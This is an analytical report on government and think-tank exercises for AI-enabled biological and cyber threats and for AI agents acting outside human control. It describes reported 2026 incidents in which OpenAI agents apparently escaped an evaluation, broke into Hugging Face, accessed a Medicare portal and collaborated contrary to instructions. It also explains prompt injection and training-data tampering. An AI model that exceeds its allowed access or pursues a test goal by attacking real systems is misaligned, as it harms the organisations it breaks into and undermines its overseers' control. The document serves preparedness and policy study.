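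If AI gives novices a large advantage, N and p rise together. Managed access and action before a developer publishes a model's parameters both become much more valuable. Checks on materials also matter more, since a novice with excellent instructions still has to buy the materials. Deterrence weakens somewhat, because a government can watch a handful of hostile states and known groups but not every resentful person with a computer. Accidents would also become more common as people without laboratory training handled dangerous material, so the players should ask for safety measures aimed at careless users as well as malicious ones.

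If AI gave experts a large advantage, the main change would be in D. The attackers would be states or groups like KILL-9, which can get around controls on materials and may have their own models, so American rules for American companies would do little to stop them. Players should instead ask for credible attribution and for vaccines and treatments that scientists can adapt quickly to an unfamiliar virus. The prospect of a fast response may also discourage a state that wants a reliable weapon.

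Attackers' ability to get around controls matters in each of these cases. The Munich players feared that attackers would use AI to evade the screening of DNA orders, and that many legitimate suppliers could not afford to detect the evasion. A committee that chooses controls on materials because it believes uplift is low could find that AI has weakened those controls. It would need to ask for both screening and regular tests of it.

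RAND's August strategy avoids betting on one level of uplift. It combines nine measures:

- three that restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools
- one that widens the screening of biological products and their buyers
- three that deter attacks through early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks
- two that detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs among companies and governments

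This is sensible when nobody knows how fast capabilities will grow, and some of the measures will take years to build. But governments cannot pay for everything at once, and a minister cannot tell from a list of nine which to fund first. RAND also finds that several of the measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone, which is a serious weakness for a committee that can advise only one president.

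The order of priority therefore depends on uplift, which nobody measures quickly enough. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a standing capacity to test new models soon after they appear and track how much they help with biological tasks. More simply, the organisers of an exercise series like Viral Uplift could tell half of the groups that AI had merely saved trained scientists some time, tell the other half that it had enabled an amateur, and compare the two sets of recommendations. Requests that appeared in both sets would be good candidates for early funding, and the rest could wait for better evidence.

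## Exercises on AI-enabled cyberattacks

Officials who rehearse a cyberattack start with more experience than those who rehearse an engineered pandemic. Criminals and states break into computer networks every day, and many governments have an agency to respond. AI makes responding harder because it helps attackers and because the AI systems that companies and public bodies have installed are new targets.

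### AI companies in the room

In June 2024, US officials and AI companies held their first joint exercise, which simulated a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks and infrastructure, ran it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with private companies. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), more than 50 AI experts from the US government, other governments and industry took part in the four-hour tabletop exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir sent officials.

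CISA did not disclose what incident the four-hour exercise simulated. Clayton Romans, an associate director at the agency, told Axios only that the exercise explored current threats and how government and companies could share information about them. He said it showed CISA and the companies whom to call at each other's offices after an AI-related incident. Having these contacts saves time at the start of an attack, and European officials were still asking for similar channels two years later.

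Participants also told Axios that an attack on an AI-enabled system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. After an ordinary hack, technicians can often isolate the infected machines and restore clean copies of the software. That may not work if someone has tampered with a model's training data, because the backup copy of the model may have the same fault. Attackers can also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as an email, so that the system does what they want instead of what its owner wants. In that case there may be no infected software to remove.

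CISA held a second exercise later in 2024 and then issued a playbook for AI security incidents. Few of RAND's players would have to handle a real incident in their jobs, but many of the people in Reston would, and they could change their procedures the following week. But officials are unlikely to talk freely about forcing OpenAI to withdraw a product while OpenAI's staff are present.

### When the state has backed the wrong model

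A conflict between a government and an AI developer was central to the FlowGPT exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The senior officials who played the cabinet started in an awkward position because the state had funded and publicly backed the company that made FlowGPT. As long as criminals could reach the model only through its developer, the government could press the company to close accounts, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model.

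Shamir and colleagues report that using that power against the developer meant admitting a failure of governance and turning on a strategic asset, which would cause political and economic damage. The players also couldn't tell how much danger they faced. They had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on voluntary assessments by a company that had good reason to play down the risk.

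Once the open-weight rival appeared in the second turn, those sacrifices achieved much less. A criminal who lost access to FlowGPT could run a copy of the other model on rented computers, where there was no account to close. The government could still protect likely victims, and players' proposals for this ranged from restricting access to the AI model to staging simulated attacks on critical systems to find weaknesses before criminals did. After the second turn, the simulated attacks look like the better option because they help against any model.

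Players also had to decide whom to warn. They could share threat intelligence only with a small group of trusted countries or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. A small group is less likely to leak, but an open-weight model is available everywhere, so the same criminals may be attacking a hostile country's hospitals, and that country's police may have the evidence that identifies them. Within each country, the players thought it would be more useful to give specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations than to warn the public broadly or stay silent.

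The two turns together suggest judging restrictions on a domestic model by how long criminals would need to get an equally good one elsewhere, since the restrictions work only until then. A year would give defenders time to repair a great many systems, which may justify the political damage, but if criminals need only three weeks, the cabinet has harmed its own industry for very little. A government therefore needs to estimate how far open-weight models trail the frontier before it decides what to do about the frontier model.

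Several of the players' priorities were things to do before a crisis. They wanted structured arrangements for developers to share information with the government, and Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and procurement as leverage to obtain it. This is good advice, because a government has most influence over a company before it pays, and a minister who waits for a crisis has to rely on the company to share the information voluntarily.

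The players also wanted governments to have their own technical capacity to evaluate AI risks. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the organisers, evaluates those risks for the British government, so the setting may have encouraged the request. The request is still reasonable, because a cabinet considering whether to shut down a product should not have to rely on the seller for evidence. The designers drew on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose chair, Yoshua Bengio, is affiliated with Mila, another organiser. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to comment on the report's technical content, so the scenario did not depend only on the organisers' opinions.

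### When a wave of attacks becomes a crisis

In the European sessions, players spent time debating what they were facing that they could have spent responding. Nobody had settled beforehand how fast or widespread AI-enabled attacks must be to count as a national crisis rather than a routine problem for the cyber agency. This classification often determines who is in charge, which emergency powers and funds are available, and whether ministers address the public. Until someone declares a crisis, each company or agency is responsible for handling the attacks that hit it.

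Cyberattacks make the decision harder because they give no obvious signal. In the Munich pandemic scenario, doctors noticed a virus they had never seen before, but a ransomware attack on a hospital looks much the same whether a skilled criminal wrote the code or a beginner had an AI model write it. AI changes how many such attacks there are and how quickly they arrive. Officials therefore have to recognise a crisis from the rate of attacks, which they can do only if they know the normal rate.

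When attacks grow quickly, even a short argument about definitions can allow much more damage, because most of the damage comes in the latest weeks. Suppose a country usually has 20 serious incidents a week, and the number begins to double weekly, to 40, then 80, then 160. After the week with 40, a cautious minister could still call the rise temporary. If the cabinet waits until the end of the week with 160, it has delayed by only two weeks, but 240 more organisations have been attacked.

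The European players also lacked a baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks. National agencies had not done one, so the cabinet could not work out which systems to help first. A threshold alone would have started the response sooner, but the cabinet still would not have known where to direct it.

One of the priorities Shamir and colleagues list is to agree on escalation thresholds in advance. A threshold could measure harm, such as the number of hospitals without access to patient records for more than a day, or require evidence that attackers used AI. A single threshold is unlikely to work for both emergency help and action against FlowGPT's developer. Harm is the better trigger for emergency help, because victims need the same help whether or not attackers used AI, and proving that they did takes time. But a government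 that shuts down a product needs evidence that the product is contributing to the damage.

Any threshold will sometimes be wrong. If it is too low, ministers will keep meeting about ordinary crime, and if it is public, a hostile state can try to stay just below it. Both problems are tolerable if reaching the threshold only obliges ministers to meet and does not commit them to a particular response. The disagreement about where to set the threshold would continue, but it would no longer take place during a crisis.

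### China as the adversary

RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario involves a state with strategic aims rather than criminals seeking money. In it, China suddenly takes the lead in AI for cyber operations. RAND ran the scenario six times before publishing its findings in March 2026. A year earlier, Jim Mitre of RAND had raised a similar possibility with the Senate Armed Services Committee, saying that AGI might produce "a decisive wonder weapon" and give a significant advantage to whoever had it first, according to The Washington Times (2025).

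A sudden lead in cyberspace would be harder to assess than a lead in missiles. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but an AI system that finds unknown software flaws leaves no comparable trace until someone uses it. The lead may also be brief, because defenders can repair a flaw once they have seen an attack that exploits it, and a rival's models may catch up within months. The leading state therefore has some reason to act early, and the trailing state has to decide how to respond before it knows how far behind it is.

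The lead may not be decisive. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations and that most cyber activity has been confined to tactical uses. He expects AI to change some causes of this shortfall more than others. A state could therefore be far ahead in finding flaws and still be unable to turn many successful break-ins into a political result. Scenarios about surprise tend to skip that step, because the players are advising a president who has just learned about the lead and has to assume the worst.

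The premise also departed from some estimates of the time. In July 2026 Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in the House of Representatives, put China three to five months behind the United States. This is a politician's judgement rather than a measurement, but if it is roughly right, the scenario reverses the actual order. Even so, theft or a single technical advance could close a gap of a few months.

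RAND's other game about a hostile China involves cyberattacks only as part of a wider campaign. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (Arnold, Doll and colleagues, 2026) covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, played the usual members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee. In the scenario, China runs a coordinated information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI, especially over job losses and doubts about safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

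The players struggled to decide who was behind events quickly enough to respond. Protest, foreign influence, computer intrusion and physical attack overlapped, though different agencies usually handle each of them. The players feared that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be too weak or too slow. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with Washington or enough understanding of the systems under attack. CISA's exercise in Reston had brought together federal and foreign officials and large companies, but a county sheriff responding to a data centre fire would also need to know whom to contact.

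Arnold and colleagues write that the hostile messages succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. A game cannot establish this. No members of the public took part, so the explanation is the players' theory of public opinion. It may be a good one, but a survey or an experiment would test it better.

Officials who have rehearsed a Chinese plot may also be too quick to see one in a genuine protest, since many people who object to AI for costing them their jobs have no connection with Beijing. Arnold and colleagues partly allow for this. Besides faster attribution and clearer leadership between federal and state authorities, they recommend retraining workers and getting credible safety commitments from AI companies, both of which would be worth having even if China never tried to exploit the issue.

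### Members of Congress against Red Kraken

On 21 July 2026, members of the House of Representatives played a war game about a Taiwan crisis against an AI agent. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, designed the game and paid for it from its general funds. It admitted the press only to the opening remarks. Republicans and Democrats from the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China took part, along with staff. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) names McCaul, two other Republicans and two Democrats among the players. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) states that the purpose was to examine what would happen if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its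 skill in finding software flaws.

The scenario begins in the summer of 2027, when China holds its largest exercise yet around Taiwan and effectively quarantines the island. American officials do not know whether an invasion will follow. They suspect that Chinese hackers are preparing to attack the transport networks that the US military would need. Players must decide which networks to defend, how closely to work with the private companies that run them, and whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

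In the game described in CSIS's *Red Kraken* (2026), each side had a limited number of tokens to place on ten "attack surfaces". Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The others were credential targeting, misinformation, sensor manipulation, logistics optimisation and prompt injection. A side won a surface by having three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent that played Beijing was also called Red Kraken and had learned from Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

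| Move | American players | Red Kraken | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread their defences over traditional infrastructure and AI systems | Concentrated on West Coast ports | Ports disrupted for about three to five days; rail and aviation kept running |
| 2 | Protected the main transport hubs but left key commercial services exposed | Attacked ports again, and also logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, carriers and terminals | Pressure on the contractors that the military depends on |
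| 3 | Continued to defend many surfaces | Attacked undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo | Corrupted the information behind decisions |

A few days' delay at a port matters when troops and ammunition have to leave through it. CSIS argues that China would measure success mainly by the time it gained while congestion spread to trucks, trains and warehouses and American leaders tried to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal or starting a war. In the last move, the ports might be open and the trains running, but planners could no longer trust the software they used to decide what to load.

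The rules favoured the attacker, which partly explains the pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 20 tokens. However the defenders place theirs, the four weakest of the ten surfaces hold at most eight in total. An attacker who can see the placement can win all four by matching those tokens and adding three more on each surface, which takes at most 20. CSIS describes Red Kraken as responding to the American moves, so a broad defence was bound to leave openings. The general finding that an attacker moves towards whatever is least protected follows almost directly from these rules.

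The gaps the players left are more informative. They thought of hubs and facilities but neglected the commercial software and services that link them. People usually picture infrastructure this way, and a real government might make the same mistake. But this was one session with one group, and CSIS would need to repeat the game with transport officials or military planners to find out how common the mistake is.

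In Red Kraken, the members of Congress saw their own choices exploited within the session. RAND's format does not offer this because its second turn is fixed, although Girven presents the games as a way to bring feedback into a largely speculative area of policy. McCaul took the exploitation of players' choices as one of the main lessons and said he was unsure whether the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of such agents. He also came away convinced that Taiwan was unprepared militarily and in cyberspace.

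CSIS goes further and claims that the game showed "how effective a trained agent can be at mimicking Beijing". It cites the resemblance between the agent's moves and earlier operations by Volt Typhoon and Silk Typhoon, two hacking groups with links to the Chinese government. But the designers had trained the agent on documented Chinese operations, so the resemblance is unsurprising. It shows that the agent can reproduce the kinds of operations China has carried out, not that it can predict what China would do in an unprecedented crisis. CSIS also has an interest in the claim, because it asks Congress to fund more games with AI agents and to work with think tanks like itself.

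Many of its other recommendations would make sense without AI. CSIS wants Congress to pass a long-term renewal of the law on sharing cyber threat information and to extend cybersecurity grants to states and cities. It wants the executive branch to use federal contracts and grants to require secure backups and procedures for operating manually. A smaller group of recommendations deals with AI directly, including limits on what AI agents may do inside a network and a tested way to return to an earlier version of a model.

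### Pressure short of war

Two further exercises on Taiwan considered an adversary that avoids open conflict. In the summer of 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank in Washington, ran a tabletop exercise called "Energy Siege" with a research centre at National Chengchi University in Taipei. Over three scenarios, China moved from diplomatic and economic pressure towards a quarantine that interrupted Taiwan's energy imports, and it used cyberattacks against the economy at each phase. FDD (2025) describes China's aim as wearing the island down without escalating.

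The organisers of a more recent simulation said in October that Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without setting off a war (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*). Their conclusion agrees with "Energy Siege", but it is weaker evidence than a record of what players did.

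Such a campaign would make the European cabinets' threshold problem worse. The criminals using FlowGPT had no reason to care whether a government declared an emergency, but a state that wants to avoid a military response will try to keep each attack too small, or too hard to attribute, to justify one. AI could help by reducing the effort needed to carry out many small attacks. A government would then need a threshold for the accumulated damage of the whole campaign, because no single incident may ever be serious enough.

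### Drills on working systems

In all these games, the players only described what they would do. *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky for CyberScoop, argues that checklists and response plans are not enough and that agencies need realistic, military-style exercises to find their blind spots before an attack. NATO's annual Cyber Coalition comes closest to that in scale. In 2026 it involved 29 NATO members, five partner states and some 1,800 soldiers and civilians over seven days. About 200 exercise leaders worked in Estonia at a military cyber range, a closed network where teams can attack and defend copies of real systems. Most participants connected from home.

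A team of NATO hackers played the enemy. National teams defended digital versions of their own countries, instead of the imaginary ally they had defended in earlier years. The Irish Times (2026) reported on the Irish team in Dublin, whose more than 90 members included soldiers, staff from the national cyber agency and the health service, and 18 people from the electricity company ESB. They had to keep the power grid running, protect a classified network and deal with interference to satellite communications. Lawyers worked alongside them, and a stream of alarming headlines and misinformation added to the pressure.

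The drill showed whether teams could keep their virtual power grids running and how quickly they could restore them, which no tabletop can do. A map showed which countries had lost their grids. One of the two Irish teams regained control of its grid after 10 or 15 minutes, and the other never lost it. The Irish officer who reported this belonged to the team and was understandably proud of it, but the recovery time she gave was observed during the drill. The cabinet players in Berlin or Paris could only say that they would ask someone to restore the power.

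Yet The Irish Times found AI "oddly peripheral" to the exercise. Alan Sewell, one of its lead planners, said, "At the moment, we don't use AI within the exercise." The drill therefore tested how well defenders cope with human hackers. In the same week, a senior NATO official warned that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, which could once be years, might shrink to hours or even minutes. Recovering in 15 minutes is impressive against human hackers, but it may bring only brief relief if the attacker can immediately look for another way in.

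The planners held back because of security and ethical concerns, and a recent incident gives those concerns some support. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models found a way onto the internet during a cyber evaluation in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for the AI community. A cyber range that allows AI attackers must be able to contain them. NATO could start by having people use AI tools under supervision on an isolated part of the range, then compare the defenders' recovery times with those from the ordinary drill.

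In early July 2026, Taiwan's government combined discussion and live drills in a two-day exercise for more than 370 government and military officials in Nantou, a county in the centre of the island. The Straits Times' *Inside Taiwan's nightmare scenario* (2026) carries an account by Reuters, whose reporters had exclusive access. Officials first spent seven hours on a tabletop exercise in which a Chinese blockade, an earthquake, sabotage, hijacked television broadcasts and a run on the banks led to an invasion. Field drills followed the next day. Officials said they had also made the tests more realistic by having professional hackers attack government networks. The minister in charge, Chi Lien-cheng, admitted that many shortcomings remained.

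The following month, Taiwan also tested the public. During a civil defence drill on 13 August, the government cut mobile internet speeds in Taipei and other parts of the north to 1 percent of normal for 30 minutes, though calls and text messages still worked. The Straits Times' *Taiwan throttles mobile internet speeds in defence drill* (2026) describes people in the basement of Taipei's main station watching saved videos and teenagers playing arcade games. The test was mild, and it left out the south and east, which are important to the military and to industry. But it did show that many people ignore an exercise they regard as routine, whereas officials in a conference room would probably have assumed that the public follows instructions.

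### How realistic the attacks are

The scenarios assume that AI already gives attackers substantial help. The evidence for this is stronger than for biological weapons, partly because researchers can test an entire cyberattack on a computer. The UK AI Security Institute gives models a simulated network and measures how far they get in attacking it. Its 2026 results were ahead of the earlier trend. Such tests are better evidence of what a model can do than of how often it would succeed in practice, since real networks may have staff who notice an intruder and cut off access.

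There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws to attack a real company's systems. This is close to what players imagine in the scenarios, but the models were pursuing the objective of a test, and no criminal had directed them.

In Taiwan, an attacker directed up to eight AI agents at once against government bodies at about the time of the Nantou drill, according to Toyo Keizai's *台湾有事なら日本の銀行が｢標的｣に！？* (2026), an article on the danger to Japanese banks in a Taiwan crisis. The Israeli security company Dream found that the attacker broke into 85 accounts in about four days and stole more than 2,500 items, including personnel records. The agents also looked for weaknesses at a government IT supplier, a nuclear safety agency and energy companies. The language used suggests that the attacker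 speaks Chinese, but nobody has identified them.

This case supports some scenarios better than others. It resembles Volt Typhoon's slow collection of access and information, which worries American officials, and RAND's players struggled with the same kind of uncertain attribution. But the reported damage was stolen data, with no loss of power. A skilled team without AI might have done the same, perhaps more slowly. Dream also sells protection against such attacks, so its account would benefit from independent confirmation.

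FlowGPT's first turn therefore requires little speculation, since criminals may want the same help that the attacker in Taiwan had. The second turn requires an open-weight model as capable as the best closed one, which depends on how quickly open developers catch up. The sudden, decisive Chinese lead in Cyber Surprise has the least support, because attacks that steal data or close a port for days are not evidence that AI can decide a conflict between major powers.

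The Paris Peace Forum (2026), a French nonprofit, argues in a white paper that policymakers can now assume in most cases that attackers use AI, but lack evidence of how much capability it adds and what effects it has. Most work over the past three years has tested models before release, and the forum says that structured cross-border reporting of actual misuse has lagged behind. Such reports would help exercise designers choose realistic scenarios. They would also show a cabinet the normal rate of AI-enabled attacks. Officials in the three European exercises could not tell whether they had a crisis because they did not know this rate.

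## Exercises on AI agents acting outside human control

In most cyber exercises someone directs the attack, even if the players cannot tell who. In the second turn of RAND's Robot Insurgency, however, players learn that no person or state was behind the scenario's cyberattack, which killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Few exercises on AI have had real events to compare them with as soon as this one did. Nine months after Smith and colleagues published their account of its four runs in October 2025, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that one of its agents had also entered an Australian government data portal in June.

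### One attack and three suspects

In the first turn, the players' fictional staffs offer options for military action against any state that seems implicated and for shutting down digital systems. The committee has to choose without knowing who attacked. Its main suspects are China, terrorists and a rogue AI agent, and each possibility would require a different relationship with Beijing.

If China was behind the attack, players regarded it as an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, players thought Washington and Beijing would have to lock down networks together before the agent spread further.

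A government cannot easily mobilise against a rival and cooperate with it at the same time. To contain an agent that runs on computers in many countries, the major powers would have to tell each other which of their networks are infected and take some of them offline. That information would be very useful to an attacker. Chinese leaders who saw American forces mobilising near Taiwan would have good reason to withhold it, and to keep their military networks running whatever the risk. But if China had launched the attack and Washington responded by offering to cooperate, Beijing would gain time and perhaps a list of damaged American systems. The phrase "mutually exclusive" slightly overstates the view of Smith and colleagues, who judge that combining rapid mobilisation with deep collaboration would be very difficult.

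The committee can decide whether to mobilise without proof that China is responsible. Let p be the probability that China is responsible, A the harm from failing to mobilise if it is, and B the harm from mobilising if it is not. Mobilising does less expected harm only if pA > (1 − p)B, or p > B/(A + B). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the committee should mobilise once China is more likely than not to be responsible. If losing China's help against a spreading agent would be four times as bad as failing to mobilise when China is responsible, p has to exceed 80 percent. Players in every run wanted the government to invest in better attribution, which would change p. Officials can also work out in advance which mistake would be worse, so that they know how much evidence to wait for.

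Players in all four runs wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses and more disruptive preventive measures. A committee that fears more attacks may therefore act against China sooner, and on weaker evidence, than it otherwise would.

The suspects also overlap more than the options do. If an agent had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, China would be both the source of the attack and the partner Washington most needed. The players saw part of this difficulty and asked for ways to trace an agent to its owner and to tell whether its attack was deliberate or accidental.

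Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, and players called these "no-regret" responses:

- strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military assets, such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker may have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

A government could still regret these measures for other reasons. Isolating a data centre may cut off a hospital that depends on it, and the players asked for estimates of the social and economic side effects of emergency measures. Strengthening defences takes time, so a government benefits most if it starts before the attack.

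### What the committee could not do

In the second turn, the committee learns who the culprit is but finds it has few ways to act on this. Players wanted to understand the agents quickly, which might require capturing a copy of the model for study. They were unsure who should do this. Some suggested a government team, and others suggested a rapid partnership with AI companies, which employ most of the people with the necessary skills. Either way, the investigators would depend on the owners of the affected networks for evidence.

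In every run, players also tried to shut down the infected machines, but they doubted that the government could do it. To shut down some machines and spare the rest, officials would need to know which machines exist and who operates them. They would also need agreements with the manufacturers, many of them foreign, and a switch that still works after an agent has taken over the software. Some players therefore wanted physical switches built into the machines. Two groups considered how the government could have introduced such switches earlier, and raised concerns about security and civil rights. Those concerns are serious because anyone who gained control of a remote switch could stop every connected vehicle in a city, and a government could also misuse it.

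The players expected that some infrastructure could not be restored quickly, so they wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. They also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need a separate, trusted means of communication. The other three groups also proposed responses that required coordination with companies and foreign governments, but apparently did not ask how to reach them. A single run could therefore have missed the problem, which supports RAND's decision to run the scenario several times.

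All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing on rogue agents, set up early enough for both sides to get to know the subject. The two governments did not agree on a channel for AI incidents until September 2026. People in China were already working on the same problem. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI in September 2025.

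A channel between Washington and Beijing would help more in the second turn than in the first. While the culprit is unknown, Washington can learn very little from a Chinese denial, because China would deny the attack whether or not it was guilty. Evidence that the same attack had damaged Chinese systems would be more useful, but Beijing might not want to reveal it.

Players in all four runs also wanted to attack the agents. Their proposals ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. Such a weapon would also destroy uninfected machines the country needed to recover. The players had no rules for weighing this damage against the chance of stopping the agents, and asked for rules of engagement for such threats.

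In every run, at least some players wanted a plan for developing and deploying AI for cyber defence even while under attack. This would mean putting more AI into networks just after losing control of other AI, but the incident at Hugging Face supports the request because the company relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the intruders.

### Whether civilians should help

Two of the four groups discussed what the public should do, and neither agreed on an answer. Some players thought the threat might justify something like wartime civil defence, with people destroying machines that could hurt them. Others replied that vigilantes might make the damage worse and wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Both groups did agree that the government would need an effective public message whatever it decided.

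The disagreement depends partly on practical details. People cannot tell by looking whether an agent controls a parked car or a warehouse robot, so a general call to destroy dangerous machines would lead them to destroy many harmless ones. Asking people to disconnect machines would do less lasting damage, because reconnecting a pump is much easier than replacing it, but it would also send them towards the kind of machines that had just killed 26 people. A useful message would have to list the types of machine that are safe to disconnect and include a warning to keep away from the rest. Preparing that list would require the same inventory as a targeted shutdown.

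Players also had to guess what the agents were trying to achieve, since the agents did not communicate. The players asked for a better understanding of a rogue agent's motives and psychology, partly so that someone could try to talk to it.

### Preparing before anyone is hurt

In July 2025, between the exercises and the publication of their results, RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study of the same danger that did not use a game. It identifies weaknesses at three stages of a response.

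Detection depends on tests that developers run before release and on their own monitoring afterwards, and independent evaluators check little of this work. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. Escalation is haphazard because companies' safety frameworks take different approaches, and no clear threshold determines when an incident becomes an emergency. Firewalls and malware detection are essential for containment but may not be enough, particularly if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The second turn of Robot Insurgency begins after containment has failed in this way.

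Somani and colleagues want governments to agree with developers on a definition and detection criteria, consider mandatory reporting, and protect employees who disclose problems. They also want developers to write escalation procedures, practise them regularly, and prepare containment measures they can use quickly. Much of this work would take place inside AI companies, whereas RAND's fictional committee hears about the problem only after people have died.

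In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran tabletop exercises about a fast-moving loss of control at a frontier AI company. IST, which describes the exercises in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

IST has since offered one way to set the missing threshold. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental compromise of control. At Level 1, warning signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real systems, or several research findings that point to the same danger. Such a scale helps people describe an incident in the same terms, but a government also has to decide what to do at each level. *AI Loss of Control Incident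 Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) addresses that decision by sorting incidents into three classes of severity so that the response can be proportionate.

A shared definition of "loss of control" has become more urgent because lawmakers already use the term. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds it in a California bill, a proposed federal act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company that has to report a loss of control under several sets of rules needs to know whether the term means the same thing in each.

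### What happened in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's own security alert to 19 July. OpenAI's investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and it made its involvement public the next day. The agents obtained limited private data. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also describes the impact as limited.

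The Australian case took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

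*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline of the incident based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had a record of the breach by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened, but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. It sent the email to an address for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

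| | Robot Insurgency | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 26 deaths; disruption across the United States | Limited private data exposed | Non-public data retrieved; no sign of access to patients' records |
| Control | Agents spreading worldwide | OpenAI could stop the test runs and lock away the model | A single agent on a research task |
| Motive | Unknown | Passing a test | Finding data on medical spending |
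| First to notice | The whole country | Hugging Face | OpenAI, weeks later |
| Source identified | After a week | Four days after the disclosure | When OpenAI reviewed its own records |

### Which assumptions held

The premise that agents would attack real systems without being directed to proved correct, though it may have been the one that looked most like science fiction in early 2025. The agents also worked together, although they were all supposed to be working separately. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents involved between 7 and 13 July. RAND's designers allowed a week for attribution, which was also reasonable, at least for Hugging Face.

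That speed is only mildly reassuring, because the developer had every record it needed and admitted responsibility. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. A hostile state would not contact its victim in this way, and in the games that Arnold and colleagues describe, players facing a Chinese influence campaign struggled to attribute it in time to respond.

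The incident was much smaller in scale than RAND's scenario. No agents seized factories, and the companies reported no physical damage. OpenAI could stop the test runs, and it later deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage. The scale was small partly because the target happened to be Hugging Face, an AI company that uses AI to defend itself. IST points out that similar intrusions could easily have done more damage at an organisation with weaker defences. The count of incidents is also incomplete. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents by the time its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry.

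The reason for the attack was more ordinary than the players might have guessed. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving a test. Many agents had found the right answer days earlier but kept going on the mistaken assumption that the scoring system required more, and the attack gained them nothing.

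A committee would have had great difficulty working this out from the attack alone. OpenAI could do so because it had records of what the agents wrote as they reasoned. Getting the developer's logs may therefore be the quickest way to give the players the insight they requested into a rogue agent's psychology. This would not work if an agent had copied itself to machines outside its developer's control, as RAND's agents presumably had.

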